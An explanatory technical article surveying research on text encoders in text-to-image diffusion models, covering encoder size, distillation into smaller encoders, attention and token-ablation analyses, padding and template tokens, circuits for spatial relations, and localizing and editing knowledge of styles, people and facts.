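Developers keep getting better images from larger text encoders, which is puzzling if a diffusion transformer needs little more than words and positions. Google's Imagen paper, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), reported that enlarging the text encoder helped much more than enlarging the U-Net. An encoder that already encodes the sentence's meaning may make it easier for the generator to learn to follow prompts, even if the generator can manage with less once trained.

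*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the technical report on an open image generator, tests three sizes of Qwen3 as the encoder for a diffusion transformer with 1 billion parameters, keeping training data and other settings the same. GenEval scores rose with encoder size, from 0.6034 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.6251 at 4 billion and 0.6477 at 14 billion. The report compares the encoder to a sensor that limits how much information is available to the rest of the system.

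That comparison does not show that small encoders lose the words. A larger encoder can only put the prompt in a more usable form, for example by drawing on what it learned in training about an unusual phrase. The three generators were also not fully trained, so the differences in score may reflect faster learning, in which case they would shrink with more training. The same report warns that GenEval no longer tracks people's preferences. One version of the Boogu model scored 0.92 while the stronger released model scored 0.85, a larger gap than the one between the encoders.

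In other comparisons, the encoder's size matters less than how the generator accesses its knowledge. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that size helped within a model family, with the score rising from 0.640 to 0.710 when they replaced the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 with the 9-billion version. But T5, with 4.7 billion parameters, scored 0.741. With Mistral, the choice of layers made a much larger difference than switching between any of these models.

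| Encoder vectors used to train the U-Net | Score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, last layer | 0.622 |
| T5, last layer | 0.741 |
| Mistral, layer 0 | 0.375 |
| Mistral, layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral, last layer | 0.675 |
| Mistral, average of all layers after normalisation | 0.769 |

Zeng and colleagues found something similar with the adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the form the generator uses. Adding a second encoder improved their generator, as others had found, but so did passing the same encoder's vectors through two separate adapters. On a test of written text in images, the score rose from 0.211 to 0.303 with a second encoder and to 0.309 with the duplicate. When both copies shared one adapter, the score was only 0.225. A single larger adapter raised it to 0.414. The duplicate added no new information, so much of the apparent benefit of a second encoder came from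 better conversion. They also found that a larger encoder was not always better.

A text-only test can predict which encoder will lead to a better image generator. For *GRAN-TED*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,641 items, each with a detailed caption, one true statement about it and several false ones that differ in small ways. They trained a small network to summarise each encoder's vectors, then checked whether the caption's summary was closer to that of the true statement than to those of the false ones. Across eight encoder set-ups, the test scores correlated at 0.99 with the scores of image generators trained with those set-ups. The correlation is still 0.96 without one weak encoder that stretches the range. The generators thus benefit from the kind of detail this test measures, at least while they are learning. The correlation is based on averages over many prompts, so it cannot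 predict how a particular prompt will turn out.

### Encoders for generators with few steps

The number of denoising steps may also affect how much of the prompt's meaning the encoder has to supply. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares SANA-1.5 and BLIP3o-NEXT, which share a generator design but use different language models as encoders. Given the prompt "Ducks float leisurely on vibrant, clear blue water" and a single step, BLIP3o-NEXT drew recognisable ducks, while SANA-1.5 left them out. The difference between them was much smaller with 20 or 30 steps. The researchers suggest that later steps let a generator correct an early misreading of the prompt.

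Researchers have proposed two properties of a good encoder, discriminability and disentanglement. To measure discriminability, they searched 118,000 captions for those with embeddings most similar to a given caption's, then measured how similar the corresponding photographs were. Disentanglement is how similar a prompt's embedding stays to the original when parts of the prompt are deleted.

| Encoder | Discriminability | Disentanglement |
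|---|---|---|
| BLIP3o-NEXT's encoder | 0.734 | 0.999 |
| CLIP | 0.730 | 0.967 |
| Gemma (used in SANA-1.5) | 0.713 | 0.987 |
| T5 | 0.634 | 0.893 |

The disentanglement score is hard to interpret because an encoder that gave every prompt the same vector would score a perfect 1 despite separating nothing. Both scores also use the average of all token vectors, which most generators don't receive. T5 ranks last on both scores but did much better than CLIP in experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, so the scores are a poor guide to encoders for multi-step generators.

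Zhao and colleagues have better evidence from training both systems to work in few steps. With four steps, BLIP3o-NEXT reached 0.90 on GenEval, close to the original model's 0.91 with 30. SANA-1.5 reached only 0.50 with four steps, though it scored 0.83 with 20. Additional training on the data used for BLIP3o-NEXT did not help. The encoder is a plausible cause of the difference, but the two systems also had different earlier training. FLUX.1 Schnell is a counterexample to any general rule, since it normally uses four steps and performed well with position-tagged words.

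### How small an encoder can a finished generator use?

In *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept a finished FLUX.1 generator fixed and trained smaller encoders to replace T5-XXL, the largest T5 model. The obvious method is to make the small encoder $\hat\tau$ reproduce the large encoder's vectors $\tau(y)$ for each prompt $y$. This failed. The small encoder gave "rat", "cat" and "man" the same embedding. The researchers then trained it to produce the same predictions in the generator $\epsilon_\theta$:

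$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \hat\tau(y)) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2$$

This loss penalises only differences that affect the picture. When T5-Base, an encoder about 50 times smaller than T5-XXL, was trained with it, people judged the resulting images tied with the originals in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. In a two-dimensional plot, T5-Base's vectors lay in a different region from those of T5-XXL. A trained generator can therefore use vectors quite unlike those it learned from, provided the differences do not affect the picture.

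The smaller encoders lost some abilities. The table gives scores for attaching colours and shapes to objects, placing objects in the picture plane, and writing the requested words.

| Encoder | Parameters | Colour | Shape | Placement | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 60 million | 72.6 | 39.6 | 25.3 | 12.0 |
| T5-Base | 220 million | 73.4 | 43.5 | 25.5 | 42.4 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | 77.8 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 57.7 |
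| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 79.1 | 57.2 | 27.2 | 59.3 |

Writing suffers most, which is consistent with the failure of averaged vectors on the same task. Placement hardly changes, but it was already poor. The drop for shapes is more surprising, because FLUX.1 attached colours to objects equally well with position-tagged words and with full embeddings. A small encoder may represent words such as "oblong" less well, in which case the drop comes from the meanings of individual words and not from how they are combined. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the training set was too small.

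The choice of training prompts had a large effect. The researchers included 4,200 prompts from the training half of the benchmark used to test colour, shape and placement. When they trained T5-Base only on captions chosen for attractive images, its average score on that benchmark was 31.1, compared with 50.3 when they used the full mixture. The small encoder can replace the large one on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but this is weak evidence that it would work on unfamiliar ones.

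## Which parts of the text embedding does the generator read?

FLUX.1 still works when its T5 encoder is replaced by one 50 times smaller, so it does not need everything in T5's output. That output includes vectors for the prompt's tokens and for the padding positions. To find out which vectors the generator uses, researchers first looked at its attention weights, and later removed or replaced vectors and compared the images.

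### Heat maps for words

In cross-attention, every image position gives every token a weight. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned these weights into a heat map for each word. Let $F^{(i)}_{t,h}[x,y,k]$ be the weight that image position $(x,y)$ gives to word $k$ in head $h$ of layer $i$ at denoising step $t$. The layers of a U-Net work on grids of different sizes, so the method enlarges each map to the size of the image (written $\tilde F$) and then adds them all up:

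$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{i,t,h} \tilde F^{(i)}_{t,h}[x,y,k]$$

To get an outline, it keeps the pixels where $D_k$ is at least some fraction $\tau$ of its maximum.

The researchers generated pictures from 100 MS-COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and outlined the objects by hand. They scored each map by intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the hand-drawn outline divided by the total area the two cover. With $\tau = 0.4$, nouns in 80 common categories averaged 64.8 per cent, compared with 20.4 for marking the whole image and 84.0 for the best network trained to outline those categories. These scores suggest that the map for "dog" usually lies over the dog. Human raters rated the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

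The maps also reflect some of the generator's errors. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the animals. In 1,000 prompts with two nouns, both objects appeared in over 70 per cent of pictures when their maps overlapped little, but in at most 36 per cent when the maps overlapped heavily. The overlap may be a result of the error, though, because if the picture contains only one animal, both words may be mapped to it.

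### Why attention is weak evidence of cause

A heat map shows only the attention weights, but a token's effect on the image also depends on its value vector. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that the start marker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 receives more than 90 per cent of the attention on average. In CLIP's text encoder, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the start marker has the same vector in every prompt and carries no information about any particular prompt.

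The vector for a word can also contain information about other words. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then changed "rusty" to "wooden", keeping the attention weights fixed. The shed became wooden too. They attribute this to adjectives attending too broadly, since the map for "rusty" covers much of the background. But "shed" comes after the adjective, so its vector may contain information about the adjective, and the shed could have turned wooden without any attention to the word "wooden".

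Another problem is that the queries come from the unfinished image, so a position may match "dog" because it already looks like a dog. Yi and colleagues found that the prompt acts mainly in the early steps, and that dropping it from the later ones barely changed the images. The heat maps add up all the steps, including those in which the prompt hardly matters. They also add up all the heads, although *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) points out that heads differ in which concepts they respond to.

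Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested whether the most-attended tokens are necessary. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, they blocked the token that received the most attention, separately for each head and step. Over 553 GenEval prompts, CLIP's score for the match between picture and prompt changed by 0.0005, less than the 0.002 they had set as the smallest difference that matters. Blocking in three layers gave a similar result. The pictures changed about six times as much as when they blocked random tokens. So heavily attended tokens affect how a picture looks, but a picture can still match the prompt without them. The test is limited because the unblocked layers could still use those tokens, and CLIP's score may miss a colour on the wrong object.

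### Generating from one token at a time

Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, isolated tokens by replacing all the others. They encode the prompt to get vectors $h_1,\dots,h_N$, and separately encode a sequence of nothing but padding to get $p_1,\dots,p_N$. For a chosen set of positions $S$, the generator receives

$$\tilde t_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

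The replacement happens after encoding, so the vectors they keep still contain whatever they picked up from the rest of the prompt.

The main experiments used FLUX.1 Schnell and 3,891 items, meaning single words or fixed expressions such as "teddy bear". A vision-language model checked whether the picture generated from one token showed the whole item. For 89 per cent of the items, at least one token was enough on its own, and usually only one or two were. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the token "Gate" was enough. T5's tokenizer cuts "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" produced a pelican. Since "lic" has nothing to do with birds, the encoder must have gathered the word's meaning at that position.

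A token that can produce an item on its own may not be the one the generator uses when it has the full prompt. The researchers therefore also removed every token that had failed to produce its item on its own. About 99 per cent of the pictures that had matched their prompts still did. Overall accuracy rose from 83.5 to 87.0 per cent, a gain of only about 12 of the 339 prompts, so the evidence that these tokens are redundant is stronger than the evidence that removing them helps.

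They also trained a one-layer classifier to predict from a token's vector, before the generator drew anything, whether the token was redundant. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time. Its reported precision and recall imply that about 70 per cent of the test tokens belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. The encoder's vectors therefore help predict what the generator will draw from a token, but only modestly.

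Kaplan and colleagues next checked whether an item's vectors produce other items from the prompt. This happened in 10.7 per cent of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a pool table. In "a green dog", the vector for "dog" showed no sign of green. FLUX.1 may have done so well when Spingarn and colleagues removed context from the vectors because most of them contained little visible context in the first place. But the method detects only what appears in a picture. If a vector recorded that its object belongs to the left of another one, a picture of that object alone would not show this.

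CLIP distributes meaning differently. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, no single token could produce the item in 55 per cent of cases. The end marker alone produced a picture matching the whole prompt 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the full set of vectors. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that a single end marker is enough for Stable Diffusion to produce a similar image. When Yi and colleagues swapped the end markers of prompts such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", the picture tended to show the object from the prompt that supplied the end marker, although some information from the words still came through.

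CLIP's training loss is a more likely cause of this concentration at the end marker than its left-to-right processing. On the text side, the loss uses only the vector computed at that marker. Processing direction does not fully explain the concentration, because SANA's encoder, Gemma, also works from left to right, and Kaplan and colleagues found no such concentration at its end. The concentration in CLIP also makes its isolated words hard to interpret, because the method replaces the end marker along with everything else.

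### Padding and chat-template tokens

Padding has no meaning of its own, but the encoder or the generator can put information there. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested both possibilities on 500 prompts with ten seeds each. To test the encoder, they kept either the prompt's vectors or the padding's vectors and replaced the rest with vectors from padding encoded on its own. They compared the resulting images with the normal ones using Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which, like the related FID, is better when lower.

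| Model | Text encoder | KID, prompt vectors only | KID, padding vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Latent diffusion (LDM) | trained with the generator | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted to the generator | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, the padding contributed almost nothing. In LLaMA-UNet, which adapts a language model to image generation, images generated from the padding alone were closer to the normal ones than images generated from the words alone. Most of the information was in the first fifth of the padding. An encoder can evidently learn to store a prompt's meaning in positions that have no word, but only if training rewards it.

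The generator can add information to the padding after the text has been encoded. In FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors change from block to block, so the team repeated the replacement before every attention block at every step. With FLUX.1, CLIP's score for the match between picture and prompt was 0.33 both for normal images and when only the prompt's vectors remained. It was 0.22 when only the padding remained, and 0.10 for padding that had never been combined with the prompt. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding produced a cosy style but not the scene. The generator seems to store working information in the padding, mostly about visual qualities.

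Newer systems have another kind of empty token. Qwen-Image puts each prompt into a chat template, and five template tokens after the prompt reach the generator. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that, for the prompt "An apple", image positions gave 23 per cent of their attention to these five tokens and 2 per cent to the two prompt tokens. When the researchers replaced the template vectors with an average over 100 prompts, most images hardly changed. The template tokens therefore contain little information about the prompt when they leave the encoder.

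The template tokens acquire the prompt's content inside the generator. Li and colleagues used a version of the generator that draws in a single step and cut off some of the template tokens' attention. The apple still appeared when these tokens could not attend to the prompt, but it disappeared once they could not attend to the image positions in both of the first two blocks. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's content enters the image positions in the first block, passes to the template tokens in the second, and returns from those tokens to the image in later blocks.

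An experiment with many more prompts supports part of this account. Li and colleagues ranked the generator's 1,440 heads by how much attention they give to the prompt's words. Switching off the top 360 for the last 80 per cent of the denoising steps lowered the GenEval score only from 76.1 to 74.7, whereas switching off 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3. After the first steps, the heads that attend most to the words are therefore among the least important. The route through the template tokens is less certain, because the blocking experiment used a single step and very simple prompts.

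### Placing two shapes with random embeddings

Large generators have thousands of combinations of heads and steps, and their training data are too varied to control. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Binxu Wang, Jingxuan Fan and Xu Pan instead trained small diffusion transformers with cross-attention from scratch on 10,000 simple images. Each image shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue. The captions describe eight spatial relations in several wordings, such as "red square is above and to the left of blue circle". Each colour word appears only half the time.

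Two models differed only in the source of their text vectors. One used T5. The other used a fixed random vector for each token, plus a code for its position, so its encoder contained no information about language and did not mix information between words. Both learned the task. The T5 model produced the correct relation in 80.8 per cent of images, and the random-vector model did so in 84.3 per cent.

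Without position codes, swapping the two objects in a caption leaves the set of vectors unchanged. The model without these codes attached the colours to the correct objects in 41.5 per cent of images, about half the rate of the other two models. The relation was also correct in half of those images, or 20.7 per cent of the total. One would expect these rates if the model assigned the colours and placed the objects at random.

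To find the responsible heads, Wang, Fan and Pan grouped image positions by the object they belong to and tokens by their role in the sentence, then averaged the attention between groups. In the model with random vectors, one head stood out for attention from the first object to the relation words. It was active from the first step, when the image was still noise, so it could not have been following an object already there. Its weights explain how. If $e_p$ is the code for image position $p$ and $r$ the vector of a relation word after the generator's first processing of the text, the match score is

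$$s_p = (W_Q\, e_p)\cdot(W_K\, r)$$

For "above", this score increases smoothly towards the top of the image. The head then adds a vector to the image positions to mark where the first object should go.

Another head, two layers later, links each object to its shape word and is most active in steps 4 to 8 of 14. The researchers took image positions that contained only their position codes and added the first head's output. The shape head then attended from the marked positions to the word "square". Without the added output, it showed no clear pattern. These results are good evidence that the two heads work in sequence.

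Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent, which is close to chance. Chance is this high because the scoring is lenient. For "above", the first object only has to be more than eight pixels higher than the second, which two randomly placed objects satisfy about 42 per cent of the time. For a diagonal relation the figure is about 18 per cent, so random placement would average about 30 per cent. Removing the shape head's attention to the object words lowered shape accuracy only from 90 to 76 per cent, so shape information must also reach the image in other ways. Other heads had little effect in either test.

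### The same task with T5

In the T5 model, the same search found no clear relation head, so the researchers blocked attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation words had little effect, even though only they state the relation. Blocking the second shape word lowered shape, colour-binding and relation accuracy by 50 per cent. Blocking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15 per cent, and blocking the end marker ruined the images.

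T5 had already copied the relation into the vector for the second shape. Wang, Fan and Pan modelled that vector as a sum of four parts:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape2}} \approx V_{\text{shape2}} + V_{\text{colour2}} + V_{\text{shape1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

The relation alone accounted for 12.1 per cent of the variation in T5's vectors and 21.3 per cent after the generator first processed them, so the generator amplifies this part. When the researchers replaced the relation word with $V_{\text{relation}}$ in the match score, they found a head that produces the same kind of gradient across the image. When they subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for another relation, the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. Because they tripled the added part, this is better evidence that it can control where objects appear than that the generator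 normally uses it. However, the blocking experiment shows that the generator normally depends on this token.

### Adding the word "the"

The training captions never put "the" before a shape. Wang, Fan and Pan added it before the second shape, as in "red square is above the blue circle", which does not change the meaning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest models.

| Text vectors | Relation, usual caption | Relation, with "the" | Colour binding, usual caption | Colour binding, with "the" |
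|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with position | 84.3 | 86.2 | 85.5 | 87.7 |
| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 82.0 | 89.4 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 80.5 |

Adding "the" worsened placement only in the T5 model, and that model's colour binding improved. The extra word shifts T5's vector for the second shape partly along the directions for certain spatial relations, and the generator responds as it would to a caption that specified position. Averaged over a balanced set of prompts, the first object appeared 34 pixels to the left of the second in an image 128 pixels wide, compared with less than one pixel for the usual captions. With random vectors, adding "the" changes only the position codes of the other words.

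The researchers attribute the T5 model's fragility to its reading both the object and the relation from a single token. The CLIP model is a problem for this explanation because it also depends mainly on the second shape word and hardly at all on the relation word, yet adding "the" did not harm it. Combining the information in one token makes such an error possible, but whether it occurs depends on how the extra word changes the encoder's vectors.

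Two generators with the same design and similar accuracy can therefore place objects by different mechanisms, and the encoder determines which one develops. Studying only T5 would show that the second shape's vector contains the relation, but not that the generator ignores the relation word. If we looked only at the generator's attention, the T5-based generator would seem to have no head for relations, because its relation head attends to a noun.

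### Do large models work the same way?

The collapse itself probably does not carry over to large models. A generator trained on millions of ordinary captions has seen "the" before nouns many times and has probably learned that it does not indicate position. The T5 model could not learn this from the toy captions. Similar failures could still occur with wording that is rare in a large model's training data.

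There is also little evidence that large models with T5 take relations from nouns. Wang, Fan and Pan examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator that uses T5, and found that it placed objects poorly, with meaningful accuracy for only 8 of 30 pairs. They blocked one word at a time in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. They describe this as consistent with the small models, but in the small T5 model the relation word hardly mattered. The result from this one prompt is not enough to settle the question.

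Using the context-free T5 vectors from Spingarn and colleagues did not lower FLUX.1's GenEval score. FLUX.1 can therefore infer relations from the separate words and their positions, as the small model with random vectors does.

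## Where is knowledge of particular objects, people and styles stored?

To draw "a house in the style of Van Gogh", a text-to-image system needs information about what Van Gogh's paintings look like. It learned this in training, so that information must be in the weights of the text encoder, the generator or both. Researchers have looked for it mostly because, if a small part of the network holds it, a developer could remove an artist's style or correct an outdated fact by changing only that part.

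### Causal tracing

Researchers use causal tracing, a method from research on language models, to look for components whose activity is enough to restore an answer the model has lost. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a language model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 per cent as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1 per cent. The researchers then repeat the noisy run, but replace some of the model's activity with the activity from the run without noise. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activity carried the information.

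Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted this to Stable Diffusion. They generated one picture normally and another with noise added to the subject's word vectors, such as those for "Van Gogh". Then they restored one layer at a time, in the text encoder or in the U-Net, where they restored it at every denoising step. Their measure was CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and of the original caption $c$. The effect of layer $a$ is

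$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{restored}}(a), c) - \mathrm{CLIPScore}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|$$

The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so the layers can be ranked by the restored picture's score alone. To decide which scores counted as a recovery, the team asked people whether restored pictures matched the caption, using ten prompts for each kind of attribute. The main captions covered objects, styles, colours and actions. The style captions combined 80 objects with seven artists or movements.

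The layers that restored the picture were spread throughout the U-Net and differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions, and a cross-attention layer in the middle restored only actions. In CLIP's text encoder, which has 12 blocks, only the first self-attention layer restored the picture. It did so for all four attributes, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh").

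The U-Net result is weak evidence about where the knowledge is. A U-Net layer's activity in the clean run contains features of the clean picture, so copying it can restore the style even if that layer's weights hold no knowledge of Van Gogh. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the entire text embedding, and copying the activity of some U-Net layers could still bring the picture close to the original.

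The first self-attention layer may be the only location found in the text encoder partly because it comes so early. Noise is added to the word vectors, and this layer is the first to combine "Van" with "Gogh", so restoring its output gives all the later layers better input. Toker and colleagues found that celebrities' faces became recognisable only in pictures generated from the encoder's last layers, which suggests that the first layer does not supply all the encoder's information about them.

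Basu and colleagues then used the location to edit the model. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes one matrix $W$ in the first self-attention layer so that a phrase such as "Van Gogh" produces the output of a replacement phrase. If $k_i$ is the matrix's input for the original phrase, $v_i$ the desired output and $W'$ the old matrix, the new one minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

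which has the exact solution

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

An edit takes less than a second. After an edit changed the US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, the pictures' CLIP-Score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for a caption naming Trump and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for one naming Biden. The same edit in any of the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect. This appears to strongly confirm the tracing result, but only for this way of editing.

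### Systems with other encoders

The single location did not appear in every system. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found it again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in SDXL, which has two CLIP text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses T5. They conclude that it arises only when a system's sole text encoder is a CLIP model. About 5 per cent of the layers in SDXL's generator could restore the picture, and none in DeepFloyd's did so strongly.

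They therefore replaced causal tracing with a more direct test, LocoGen. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers in the generator the embedding of a prompt that omits the item, such as "a painting" in place of "Van Gogh", while the other cross-attention layers receive the embedding of the full prompt. It tries every group of neighbouring layers and selects the one that removes the item most completely.

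In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects and facts. In SDXL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, made with and without the replacement, and confirmed the change in 92.58 per cent of cases. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. Layers starting at 6 controlled "The British Monarch", and layers starting at 12 controlled "The President of the United States".

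LocoGen finds the layers where the generator takes in the request for Van Gogh's style, but the knowledge of how he painted may be stored elsewhere. If a layer receives "a painting" instead of a prompt naming Van Gogh, later layers may still be able to produce his brushwork but lack the input that would trigger it.

The team also edited the key and value matrices of the layers they had found, using a formula like Diff-QuickFix's. This worked in the Stable Diffusion models and SDXL but not in DeepFloyd. The edit changes how the generator reads the last token of the subject. In CLIP, this token contains most of the important information about the subject. In T5, which processes text in both directions, later tokens also contain information about the subject, and the edit doesn't change how the generator reads those tokens.

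### Changing a fact in every later image

Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, edited an MLP in CLIP's text encoder instead of an attention layer. They treat the MLP's second matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k^*$ is the average input to $W$ at the last token of the subject, for example "States" in several sentences about the President of the United States. They find the value $v^*$ by optimisation. It has to make the encoder's final vector for the whole phrase resemble that of "Joe Biden" and differ from those of "Donald Trump" and of unrelated captions. The edited matrix is

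$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$, while another key $k$ gets a new value only in proportion to $(C^{-1}k^*)\cdot k$, which is small for most unrelated phrases.

The researchers compared ReFACT with TIME, an earlier method by Hadas Orgad, Bahjat Kawar and Yonatan Belinkov that edits the generator's cross-attention matrices. ReFACT changes 0.24 per cent of the system's parameters, and TIME changes 1.95 per cent. The edits in one test set change default assumptions, such as the colour of roses, and those in the other change who holds a role or what an object looks like. A separate CLIP model judged the pictures. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method's edits succeeded on the edited prompt and on related prompts, and how often pictures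 from unrelated prompts remained correct.

| Test set | Method | Edited prompt | Related prompts | Unrelated prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | no edit | 4.3 | 6.2 | 95.7 | 12.67 |
| Assumptions | TIME | 83.2 | 64.1 | 76.0 | 12.10 |
| Assumptions | ReFACT | 98.2 | 88.0 | 79.2 | 12.48 |
| Roles and appearances | no edit | 1.2 | 3.8 | 99.4 | 12.67 |
| Roles and appearances | TIME | 52.2 | 42.7 | 75.4 | 17.56 |
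| Roles and appearances | ReFACT | 93.4 | 86.8 | 95.4 | 12.47 |

ReFACT was better at changing the fact, and on roles and appearances it did much less damage. The comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because it is designed for old and new prompts that share words ("a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses"), so the team had to adapt it. On assumptions, both methods spoiled many unrelated pictures. An unedited system given the new fact in the prompt still did better than ReFACT on related prompts, scoring 93.3 and 96.7 per cent. When the researchers used ReFACT to make a celebrity wear glasses, the whole face changed, a side effect that TIME did not have.

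Cross-attention edits can also remove many concepts. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports erasing up to 100 concepts from Stable Diffusion, which then did about as well as before on ordinary captions.

ReFACT makes the text encoder produce a vector for "The President of the United States" that is like the one for "Joe Biden". This does not add Biden's face to the encoder, since the generator already draws him from that vector. The method could not by itself give the role to a person the system had never seen, so Arad and colleagues first had to fine-tune the system on pictures of that person. This suggests that the encoder records who or what a phrase refers to, while much of the knowledge of what that person or thing looks like is in the generator.

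### Knowledge in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for artists, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content in three newer generators: PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. They measured how much each text token adds to the image positions in each block. For text token $j$ and image position $i$ this is

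$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\; v^{h}_{j}\, W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert_2$$

where $h$ runs over the attention heads, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ the head's output matrix. Unlike the heat maps of Tang and colleagues, this includes the value vectors. To test the blocks with the highest totals, the researchers gave them a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and checked whether Batman disappeared.

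A few blocks often controlled an item, as in the U-Nets, but which blocks and how many depended on the model and the item. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, changing the selected blocks removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. In PixArt-α, changing four of the 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80 per cent of the artists' styles, but removing Van Gogh's took about 12 blocks.

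The test is harder to interpret for FLUX because its text vectors change inside the generator. The replacement vectors come from a second run that is generating a different picture, so they may contain information about that picture as well as the neutral wording.

The attention measure also failed to pick the most influential blocks. Zarei and colleagues tried all 28 groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α, including groups that wrap round from the last block to the first. The best group lowered a style-similarity score from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks chosen by attention lowered it to 0.778, even though these did not have to be neighbours. The difference is small, and the attention method is about 28 times faster.

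The team then removed 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α by fine-tuning only five blocks. This erased the styles about as well as fine-tuning all 28 blocks, and did less harm to other pictures. The result is useful for developers, but it does not show that five other blocks would have done worse.

These experiments concern the generator, so they do not show whether the encoders of newer systems have a single location like CLIP's. The results for SDXL and DeepFloyd are a reason to doubt that they do.

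The location also depends on whether the prompt specifies the property. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person" and trained probes to predict the person's gender, age or race from the generator's activity. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. This makes sense, because pictures from the same prompt differ only in their seed.

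### Does a successful edit show where the knowledge is?

In language models, a successful edit has proved to be weak evidence of where a fact is stored, though researchers often use edits to confirm a location. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and used the editing method ROME to replace each fact at several layers. If editing confirmed location, edits should work best in the layers where tracing had found the fact. But at layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

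These edits had an average score above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, the result was similar for other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, and for other editing methods. Across all of them, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model adds in other layers. Tracing shows where a model carries a fact while it runs, which need not be the best place to change it.

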